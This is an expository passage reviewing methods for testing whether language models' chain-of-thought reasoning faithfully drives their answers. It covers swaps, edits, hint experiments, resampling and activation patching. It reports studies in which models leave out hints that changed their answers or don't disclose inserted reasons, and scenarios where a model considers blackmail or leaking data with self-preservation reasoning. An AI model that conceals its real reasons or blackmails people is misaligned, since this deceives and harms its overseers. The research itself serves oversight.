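In one training run, $S$ rose by 1.24 points, of which 1.15 came from answering more questions and 0.09 from the change in $L$. Han stresses that this equation is true of any two models, whatever caused the change. A change in $L$ doesn't show that a model has become more inclined to stereotype, because the two models answer different questions. After later safety training, $L$ rose from 86% to 93%, although the model gave far fewer stereotyped answers. It declined to answer 59% of the questions it had previously answered with a stereotype and 75% of those it had answered against one, so stereotyped answers made up a larger share of the remaining answers.

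## Swapping and editing the chain of thought

Replay also works within a single model, using a saved chain of thought instead of a saved prompt. Suppose a multiple-choice question appears in a neutral prompt and in a biased prompt that adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Swapping the reasoning between the two prompts separates the opinion's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning.

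### The four combinations

1. Run the question many times with each prompt, and save each reasoning text without its final answer.
2. Paste every saved text after both prompts, including the prompt that produced it, so that all the answers follow pasted text.
3. Read off the probability that the model answers A, or let it answer repeatedly and count.
4. Average over the texts for each question, then over questions.

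Here is an invented result, with the probability of answer A in each combination:

| | Neutral reasoning | Biased reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral prompt | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Biased prompt | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The total effect of the professor's opinion is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If the prompt changes first, the direct effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and the indirect effect under the biased prompt is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If the reasoning changes first, the indirect effect is 0.40 and the direct effect is 0.20. The reasoning accounts for either five sixths or two thirds of the total, depending on the order. Some studies measure both effects from the neutral pair, which here gives a direct effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.40, leaving 0.10 of the total unassigned.

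A large indirect effect shows that the text can carry the prompt's effect to the answer, but not that the model was undecided when it started to write. The model may have settled on A as soon as it read the professor's opinion, then written an argument for A. That argument would still raise the probability of A when pasted after the neutral prompt.

### Swapping the question as well as the reasoning

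*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) describes itself as the first study to use mediation analysis to test whether language models rely on their reasoning. In its causal graph, the question affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. The treatment is a change to the question. GPT-4 rewrote each question so that the answer might change, and the researchers removed poor rewrites by hand. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" With this change, the reasoning is no longer that the two gods represent different things, but that both rule the sea.

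The indirect effect is the drop in accuracy when the original question comes with the reasoning for the rewritten one. The direct effect is the drop when the rewritten question comes with the original reasoning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave these results in percentage points, using reasoning that each model wrote itself:

| Task | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, indirect | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
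| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 9.1 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.0 | 56.3 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Causal understanding | 27.4 | 21.1 | 48.0 | 29.1 |

Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 treated the swapped steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones, which explains its small indirect effect in mathematics. Ignoring the swapped steps was sensible because they belonged to a different problem. A swapped question is therefore harder to interpret than the professor example, where both reasoning texts address the same question.

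Paul and colleagues also tested twelve models, including ChatGPT, on reasoning that GPT-4 had written. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA was only 2.6 points, compared with 15.3 for its own reasoning, so a model's response to another model's text is a poor guide to how it uses its own. They suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from relying on their reasoning, because models trained this way had larger direct effects than indirect ones. That was true of Llama-2-7B-Chat on all three tasks, but on GSM8K, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 57.8 points and a direct effect of 16.6.

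Measuring effects as lost accuracy is also a problem because the loss can't exceed the model's original accuracy. For Llama-3-70B, the indirect effect on GSM8K fell from 67 points on problems with two reasoning steps to 38 points on those with six. Paul and colleagues interpret this as weaker reliance on longer reasoning. But the model probably also solved fewer of the longer problems, which would shrink the effect even if it relied on its reasoning just as much. Recording how often the answer changes, or the probability of a particular answer, avoids this problem.

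### Working out the graph from two kinds of edit

Bao and colleagues edited the reasoning and the instruction separately to decide which of the four causal graphs fits each combination of model and task. Across four models and six tasks, the results were as follows:

| Graph | Changing the reasoning changes accuracy | Changing the instruction changes accuracy | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
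| Causal chain | Yes | No | 4 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 |
| Fully connected | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 |

The invented table above is an example of the fully connected graph, because the probability of A changes both between rows and between columns.

On addition, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same common-cause pattern as GPT-4, but the misleading hint lowered its accuracy more, from 78.2% to 22.8%. On GSM8K, it showed a causal chain instead. Correct worked steps raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 100%, random numbers in the steps cut it to 1.8%, and the hint made no difference.

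A common cause also explains why the answer can be right when the steps are wrong. On addition, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasoning was incorrect, its answer was still correct more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4, this happened 74% of the time. Improving the reasoning would do little to make these models better at addition.

The graph can also change with the prompt. When Bao and colleagues added two worked examples, the average effect of changing GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasoning rose from 21 to 25 points, and the average effect of changing the instruction fell from 12 to 6. But the edits were drastic, and a model that responds to random digits in its reasoning may not respond to the slight change of emphasis that a professor's opinion produces. These tests therefore show whether the answer can depend on the reasoning, but not how much of a particular cue's effect passes through it.

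### Editing a structure that determines the answer

With free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each point in a list as true or false, and the grade is the number of points marked true. If an edit changes one point from true to false, the grade must fall by one.

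The researchers tested 12 open models from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran without their built-in reasoning mode. Each model first wrote a structure and an answer. The researchers then edited the structure, correcting it if it was wrong and introducing an error if it was right. They gave the model the same question with the edited structure in place of its own, and let it write only the answer.

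This table shows how often answers matched the structure, averaged over the 12 models:

| Task | Structure and edit | Match before the edit | Match after the edit | Match both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Checklist; change true to false or the reverse | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims (AVeriTeC) | Yes-or-no answers to sub-questions; reverse some of them | 70% | 55% | 46% |
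| Checking claims against a table (TabFact) | Query on the table; change a column or an operator | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | Record of each variable's value; change one value | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between how often the answer matches the structure before the edit and how often it matches both before and after. They conclude that the structures influence the answer without reliably determining it. But requiring two matches can only lower the rate, so part of that gap would appear even if the edit had no effect. Comparing the rates before and after the edit directly gives more mixed results. The match rate fell by 15 or 16 points on factual claims and programs and by only 5 on chemistry, and it rose by 19 on tables.

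The program task provides the clearest sign that models bypass the structure. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 8. The researchers changed the 4 to a 7. A model that follows the edited record should then answer 14, while one that rereads the function will still answer 8. Larger Qwen models usually did not follow the edited record. The largest model's match rate fell from 74% to 17%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate stayed at 26%. This fits the researchers' explanation that models that are better at programming can work out the answer directly from the code.

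Other low rates probably result from how the answers were formatted. On factual claims, the largest Qwen model matched the edited structure in 12% of cases, and a firmer instruction to trust the structure lowered its accuracy to 0%. Guessing between the two possible verdicts should be right about half the time, so the model was most likely writing answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. A study of this kind should report unreadable answers separately from answers that ignore the edit.

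### Why models followed errors more often than corrections

Most models followed edits that introduced errors more often than corrections. The difference was largest on chemistry and tables, and smallest on factual claims. Somov and colleagues conclude that an edit can more easily make a correct answer wrong than fix an incorrect one, and that the model's response also depends on whether the question gives it another way to reach the answer.

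The comparison doesn't isolate the direction of the edit, because errors were added on questions where the model had got the structure right, and corrections were made on questions where it had got the structure wrong. The second group of questions is probably harder, so a model may also fail to work out the answer from a correct structure. Whatever caused the model's first error is also still in the question and may lead it to repeat its original answer.

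A researcher could separate these explanations by taking only the questions where the model's structure was wrong and inserting either the correct structure or a different wrong one. If the model still followed wrong structures more often than correct ones, question difficulty would not explain the asymmetry.

Corrections sometimes work. One student's answer deserved 2 points, but Qwen-3 8B gave it 6, which didn't match the model's own checklist either, since only four items were marked true. After the researchers inserted the correct checklist, the model graded the answer 2.

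Somov and colleagues also tried to make models follow the structure more reliably. Stronger instructions had inconsistent effects. For Qwen-3 8B, they raised the share of cases that matched both times from 52% to 63% on chemistry but lowered it from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Training the model to prefer answers that follow an edited structure raised the chemistry figure to 73%.

Letting a program compute the answer worked best. The model copied the structure into a request to the program, and the gap between matching once and matching both times fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. That is plausible for adding up a checklist, but they explain the results on the program task by saying that the models skipped the record. The tool would close the gap under either explanation,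 because the model only has to copy the edited text. If a bank wants loan decisions to follow a checklist that staff can correct, it should have ordinary software calculate the decision from the checklist.

### Hints that the reasoning may not mention

Editing the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it, while hint experiments test whether the reasoning mentions something that changed the answer. In a hint experiment, the researcher adds a cue to the prompt that suggests an answer, such as a professor's opinion, and finds the questions where the model switches to that answer. The mention rate is the share of those questions where the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

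This design goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they positioned the correct answers in the worked examples so as to hint at an answer, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the design to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

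Young repeated the test on 12 newer or more varied open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 responses in which a hint had changed the answer. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a mention rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining cases raised it to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

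For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the panel method gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. In 883 of these cases only the panel method found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude did. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often not as a reason for the answer. The choice of method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the panel method and seventh with Claude. A report should state its exact criterion and, ideally, give results under more than one.

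Results also depend on whether the researcher reads the model's thinking text or only its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that when models followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%. Someone reading only the visible answers would miss most of the mentions.

Some of the switched answers may have nothing to do with the hint's content. When a model is unsure, almost any change to the prompt can move it to another option, even at temperature zero. Suppose adding a hint to 1,000 four-option questions moves 90 answers to the suggested option and 20 to each of the two other options. About 20 of the 90 would probably have moved whatever the hint suggested. Even if the model mentioned the hint every time its content changed the answer, the mention rate would be only 70/90,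 or 78%. The 12.4% figure in the religious loan study is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Why the mention rate is not the indirect effect

The mention rate and the indirect effect can be far apart. In one invented case, every biased reasoning text begins "The professor suggests A" and then works through the question exactly as the neutral texts do. The probability of A is 0.20 with the neutral prompt and 0.60 with the biased one, whichever reasoning text follows the prompt. The mention rate is therefore 100%, but the indirect effect is zero.

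In the second case, the reasoning never mentions the professor but emphasizes the evidence for A. The probability of A is 0.20 with neutral reasoning and 0.60 with biased reasoning, regardless of the prompt. The whole effect therefore passes through the reasoning, even though the mention rate is zero.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether a model's reasoning can carry the effect of a hint without mentioning it. They gave three small models from the Llama and Gemma families questions from three sets, with and without a hint in the form of a professor's opinion. At least 80% of the reasoning texts that led to a switched answer did not mention the hint. They then ran the swap on reasoning that did not mention the hint and recorded the probability of the suggested answer. The indirect effect was above zero for every model and question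 set.

The split between direct and indirect effects varied with the model and the type of hint. When the prompt included the professor's opinion, Gemma had the larger direct effect on two question sets, while Llama-3-8B had the larger indirect effect on two. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt gave the answer in its metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct options in the examples. In a further test, metadata hints had a negative indirect effect on Qwen-3-32B, meaning that the reasoning the model wrote after the hint made the suggested answer less likely.

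There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. First, the model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some texts classed as not mentioning it may have named the professor. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained no hint words, and the findings held. Second, they always chose the suggested answer from the options the tested model had not picked, and any sentence that disturbed the reasoning would tend to move some probability towards those options. Testing an irrelevant sentence about the professor would show how much of the indirect effect comes from disturbance alone.

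Zaman and Srivastava also argue that an explanation that omits a hint is often incomplete rather than false. They sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma with 16 responses. It barely rose for the metadata and black-square hints in the small models. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but not that any one response is likely to. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time.

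*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes finding where a hint enters the reasoning by cutting the text at different points and letting the model continue from each. It contrasts a hint that leads to one plainly illogical step with a hint that adds a slight bias throughout. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer rises from 0.20 to 0.75. If the whole rise follows one sentence, a reader could examine that sentence, but if the probability rises by 0.05 after each of eleven sentences, no single sentence may look wrong.

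### Accuracy, dependence and reporting

Researchers often use the word "faithful" for several properties that need different tests:

| Question | What to compare |
| --- | --- |
| Does reasoning improve accuracy? | Accuracy with and without the reasoning |
| Does the answer depend on the reasoning? | Answers to one prompt followed by different reasoning texts |
| Does the reasoning report the real causes? | The causes it names, and the causes that change the answer when the researcher varies them |

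An answer can depend on reasoning that makes it worse. In Somov and colleagues' fact-checking task, asking for a checklist lowered average accuracy from 82% to 61% across the 11 models tested with and without one, although the models often followed the checklist, even after it was edited. Accuracy can also improve without the answer depending more on the reasoning. Training Qwen-3 8B to follow edited structures raised its accuracy on this task from 63% to 92%, but the share of cases in which its answer matched the checklist both before and after the edit went from 31% to 29%.

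*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) uses questions about social stereotypes to distinguish whether reasoning improves accuracy from whether answers depend on its content. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models less biased and others more so. But inserting a model's own biased reasoning made its answers more biased, and inserting unbiased reasoning generally made them less so. A model's answers can therefore depend on the content of its reasoning even when reasoning doesn't improve them on average.

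Even when a model's output depends on its reasoning, the model may not report that honestly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts reasons for omissions into a model's thinking text, for example that Einstein should be left out because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. It then checks whether the model leaves out Einstein and whether it admits why. Overall, the inserted reasons affected the outputs, but the models didn't disclose this. Because the researchers inserted the reasons themselves, they can distinguish a failure to use the reasoning from a failure to report it.

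## Whether an edited chain of thought is a fair test

When a researcher edits a chain of thought or pastes in one from another run, the model must continue from text it might never have written. Its answer may then reflect how it handles odd text, not how it normally uses its reasoning. For example, it may correct the inserted text, treat it as tampering, or do worse because the edit disrupted the usual format. These reactions can make the model look either less or more dependent on its reasoning than it is.

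### Repairing a planted error

Suppose a model is working out 12 × 15 + 20 and writes "12 × 15 = 180". A researcher changes the 180 to 190. A model that follows its reasoning should now answer 210, and one that ignores it will answer 200. But a model that reads the false step and writes "Wait, 12 × 15 is 180" will also answer 200. The test would count this model as ignoring its reasoning, although it read the step and corrected it.

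If a model relies on the written step in a share $d$ of problems and repairs the inserted error in a share $r$ of those, its answer changes in $d(1 - r)$ of problems. With $d = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, that is 18%. A second model that relies on the step in 30% of problems and never repairs the error would change its answer in 30%, so the test would wrongly rank it as more dependent on its reasoning than the first.

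Models trained to reason at length often repair edited chains of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, changed each one at one of five points, and had the model that wrote it continue eight times. The seven kinds of change included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, more than half of the continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Every model had already solved all of these problems, so recovery is probably less reliable on harder ones. Larger models generally recovered more often, so the bias may be worse in the models people most want to study.

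The models often expressed doubt, with words such as "wait", before they recovered, and irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. Researchers should therefore record the length of the continuation and any corrections in it, as well as the final answer.

If the model has to answer immediately after the edit, as Somov and colleagues required, it can't correct the edited reasoning in writing. But it may still work out the right answer without writing out the steps. *RFEval* (2026) uses the term "silent corrections" for final answers that are right but don't fit the reasoning before them.

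### Suspicion and disrupted format

Models suspecting an edit seems to be a smaller problem than models repairing it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They modified half of the chains of thought and asked the models to say which ones. When the prompt warned of possible changes, accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, often not significantly, even when the second half of the text was missing. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

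The models were better at locating an irrelevant step when they were told that the researchers had inserted one. On one set of questions, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. A plainly off-topic insertion is therefore the riskiest kind of edit.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that models tend to say yes when asked whether they noticed a change. A model that always said yes would score 50% in this design, so low accuracy may partly reflect that tendency. Napa and colleagues also could not test the leading commercial models, because their services don't let researchers supply the start of the reasoning. Together, the two studies suggest that open models usually fix a planted error without identifying it as someone else's edit.

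Edits can also exaggerate how much a model relies on its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, finds that disrupting the format of the reasoning can change decisions by itself. It therefore compares part of the real reasoning with neutral filler, and finds a modest but statistically reliable effect of the content. Suppose that deleting the reasoning changes 30% of loan decisions, and replacing it with filler of the same length changes 24%. Most of the 30% then comes from losing the usual format, and only about 6 points are evidence that the content matters.

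The style of an edited chain of thought can also affect the model's answer. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt and reached the right answer less often. A researcher who changes a fact by rewriting the whole passage should include a control passage that states the original fact in the new style.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

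Resampling avoids foreign text by letting the model write the alternatives itself. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use it to measure how much a sentence matters:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence and everything after it.
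3. Drop the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

If $p(a)$ is the share of runs with answer $a$ after the original sentence, and $p'(a)$ is the share after a different one, the measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of runs with the sentence and in 40% without it, and otherwise answers 20. Then $D = 0.4\ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.1)$, or about 0.75. The divergence doesn't show which answer the sentence made more likely. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference in probability, here 50 percentage points, is easier to interpret. The divergence can't be negative, so chance differences between runs push the average estimate above zero even if the sentence has no effect. Comparing two batches of runs from the same starting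 point shows how large that error is.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to the model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they examined one correct and one incorrect text, which averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty changed the answers more than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

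An older method, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, ranked calculations as most important. The question of how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666 shows why the two methods differ. The model first heads towards the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the share of runs that end with the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 misses this effect because the model has not yet done the conversion.

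Resampling is also a better way to find sentences that affect an answer than looking for sentences that tend to appear with it. *Thought Branches* reports that when Qwen3-8B evaluated résumés, "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a rejection 99% of the time. That sentence had a tiny effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

*Thought Branches* also compares resampled sentences with artificial ones in scenarios where a model may blackmail someone or leak private information. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different run of the same model. These insertions had little effect on how often the model went ahead. Sentences with similar meanings that the model wrote itself at that point had much larger effects, in some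 cases eliminating the behaviour.

The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 67% of the resampled sentences changed the model's plan in the text around them, compared with 62% to 65% of the others. The resampled sentences may also have had stronger content. A handwritten sentence might be "I should consider the ethics", while the model's own might be "A threat would be wrong, so I'll write to the board", which already contains a decision. The researchers matched meanings with a numerical similarity score, which may not reflect that difference. Still, the results show that a failed insertion is weak evidence that an idea has no influence on the model.

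### What resampling leaves mixed together

Replacing a sentence can change everything the model writes after it, so resampling the rest of the text estimates the replacement's total effect. Suppose that replacing "the debts are worrying" in a loan decision raises the approval rate by 20 points. The replacement may have changed how the model judged the debts, or it may have led the model to write less and overlook a missed payment. The 20 points include any effect through either path, and we can't separate the two using the final answers alone.

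Resampling can also miss a reason that isn't needed on its own. If either the debts or the missed payment would be enough for a rejection, removing the sentence about just one of them leaves the decision unchanged. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Resampling is also harder when the model nearly always writes the same thing at a given point. If 95 of 100 new sentences repeat the old one, only five runs remain for the comparison, and those five may be unusual.

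An idea that has been removed can also return later in the text. *Thought Branches* therefore counts how many times the researchers must resample before the idea stops returning, and measures its effect using only runs in which it never reappears. In the blackmail scenario, with four open reasoning models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while statements that set out a plan had a larger effect.

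Keeping only the runs where an idea never returns introduces a bias, because it selects runs by what happened after the edit. Suppose the executive's affair is removed from the reasoning. Half of the runs then happen to turn to a polite appeal, which doesn't involve the affair, and the other half mention the affair again and end in blackmail. None of the selected runs would contain blackmail. Removing the affair would seem to have prevented it, but the result would partly reflect which runs happened to turn to an appeal.

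Selection also complicates the study's test of hints. The researchers took 40 questions on which a professor's opinion made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at least 10 points more likely to give the suggested wrong answer. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the professor, then pasted the beginning of it after a prompt without the hint. The model gave the suggested answer more often as they included more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual.

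This result supports the view that hints bias many small steps. But the selected texts all ended with the suggested answer, and almost any such text would make that answer more likely as more of it is included. A useful comparison would be texts that reached the same answer without a hint. "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, so the hint may make the model less likely to reconsider. This finding doesn't depend on the choice of texts because it covers all the saved reasoning.

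### Changing the signals inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can keep the text of the reasoning the same and change the model's activations (its internal signals) at the reasoning tokens. Later tokens use the activations of earlier ones through attention. Researchers can block attention to the reasoning tokens, or replace the activations at those tokens with activations from another run, which is called patching.

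To isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. The results correlated with those from resampling at only 0.20 on average (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27), or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes indirect effects. But blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so the objection to edited text applies here too.

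In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) use patching to measure whether an answer depends on the reasoning tokens. They run a model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without it, then move activations from the second run into the reasoning positions of the first, one layer at a time. Let $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ be the resulting drop in the log-probability of a reference answer, and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ the average drop from patching the same number of randomly chosen other positions. Apart from adjustments for very small drops, their mediation index for that layer is

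$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. The researchers call one minus the index "bypass".

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested 11 models, none larger than about 14 billion parameters, on 20 general-knowledge questions from StrategyQA. The index, averaged over layers, was highest for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct (0.123) and Phi-4-mini-reasoning (0.082). It was zero for Qwen3-4B, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and only 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning. For DialoGPT-large, an old dialogue model, the index ranged from 0 to 0.868 on 20 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and was almost always zero on ten questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that some models can produce plausible reasoning while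 hardly depending on it, and that a larger model doesn't necessarily depend on it more.

The experiments don't establish this, because the models did not write the reasoning. For StrategyQA and GSM8K, the prompt contained supporting facts or a worked solution from the dataset. For TruthfulQA, it contained only "Let's think step by step", so there was no reasoning to bypass.

A zero on the index is also ambiguous. The random control positions can include words from the question, which the model needs. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.3 and patching the control positions lowers it by 0.4, the index is zero despite the drop of 0.3. The researchers themselves point out that if a model reads the reasoning at layer 10 and copies what it needs to another position, patching the reasoning at layer 20 has no effect, even though the model used the reasoning. An average over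 layers therefore partly measures how long the information stays at the reasoning positions. The published figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are also identical in every column, which may be a reporting error.

### Corrupting a step and reading the model's scores

A second study from 2026, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues), corrupts one step, removes all later steps and records the margin between the model's scores for the correct answer and its closest rival, instead of checking whether the answer changes. Despite the word "mechanistic" in the title, this main measure relies on editing the text, so the objection to unnatural edits applies. The researchers limited the problem by keeping the corrupted step close to the original in length and rejecting edits to which the model assigned too low a probability.

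They used 100 examples for each of three tasks: matching brackets, logical deduction with invented categories (PrOntoQA) and GSM8K. This table shows the average percentage of the margin that the model lost:

| Model | Brackets | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

On PrOntoQA, Gemma was right 99% of the time, but corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues infer that it settles on an answer in advance and that the reasoning only interferes. The edit itself may explain the result more simply. A typical corruption changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative statement could push the model towards "False", which is sometimes the right answer. Separate results for true and false questions would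 help test this.

The large drops on GSM8K are also hard to interpret. The corrupted text lacks every step after the error, often including the calculation that gives the answer, so part of the drop may come from the missing steps. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a small drop may mean that the steps before the error were already enough to reach the answer.

They also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the text, after which steps contribute little. But the horizon ranges from 63% to 100% across the nine combinations of model and task, and in two of them it is the last step. It varies too much to support a general rule for shortening a chain of thought.

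### Removing features shared with a direct answer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) change only the activations. They test five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. Each model answers once directly and once after reasoning. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks down the activations at the answer position into features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The researchers take the features active in both runs, remove them from the direct run, and measure how much the probability of that run's answer falls.

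Removing shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. The effect usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B on logic questions. The closeness of the match between the two runs' features poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with an above-median match had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

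A model that ignores its reasoning completely could also produce the large drop that Wang and colleagues treat as evidence of faithful reasoning. Such a model would compute its answer from the question in the same way in both runs, so the same features would be important, and removing them would lower the probability. The study also includes only cases where the two answers agree. It shows that the features behind a direct answer are still active after the model has reasoned. The researchers would have to change the reasoning text, or the signals coming from it, to test whether that text contributes to the answer.

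### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | What the researcher changes | How natural the result is | Access needed | Effect estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing or swapping text | Words at a chosen point, or the whole reasoning | Often unnatural, though text from the same model and question may fit well | A way to supply the reasoning; answer scores for some measures | The effect of that particular text, including any repair |
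| Resampling | One sentence, and through it everything after | Natural, because the model writes every continuation | A way to continue from partial reasoning, and many runs | The total effect of the sentence compared with what the model would otherwise write |
| Changing internal signals | Activations or attention, with the words fixed | Natural words, but possibly an internal state that never occurs normally | The model's weights | The answer's dependence on those signals at a given layer and position |

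These approaches can give different results without any of them being wrong. If a planted error has little effect but resampling the same sentence has a large one, the model may be repairing the error, in which case the continuation would contain corrections. If the planted error has the larger effect, the model may depend on its reasoning in a way that rarely matters in practice, because it never writes anything like the inserted text. The edit may also have disrupted the format, which can be tested by inserting neutral filler instead.

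Text edits and internal patches can give different results because the words and the activations at those words are different mediators. In the earlier swap example, the professor's opinion had a direct effect of 10 percentage points, because it raised the probability of answer A from 0.20 to 0.30 with the same neutral reasoning after both prompts. But the activations at the reasoning words can still differ, since the model computes them after reading the prompt. If the researcher patches in the activations from the neutral run and the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.22, then 8 of the 10 points passed through those activations, and someone reading the reasoning could not detect this influence because the words were the same.

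No single method can be assumed correct and used to check the others, because, as *SIFT* (2026) points out, researchers can't directly observe whether the computation described in the reasoning produced the answer. But they can test each method on tasks where they know roughly what it should find. If a model solves 5% of problems when it answers at once, 5% after meaningless filler and 95% after its own reasoning, its answers must depend on what the reasoning contains. A method that misses this dependence shouldn't be trusted when it finds none in loan decisions.

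## Using the chain of thought to remove hidden bias

A mediator can also help measure a treatment's total effect when something hidden influences both the treatment and the outcome. Several recent studies apply this method, Pearl's front-door adjustment, to language models, with the chain of thought as the mediator. Their aim is to remove biases that a model acquired in training and so get more accurate answers.

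### How front-door adjustment works

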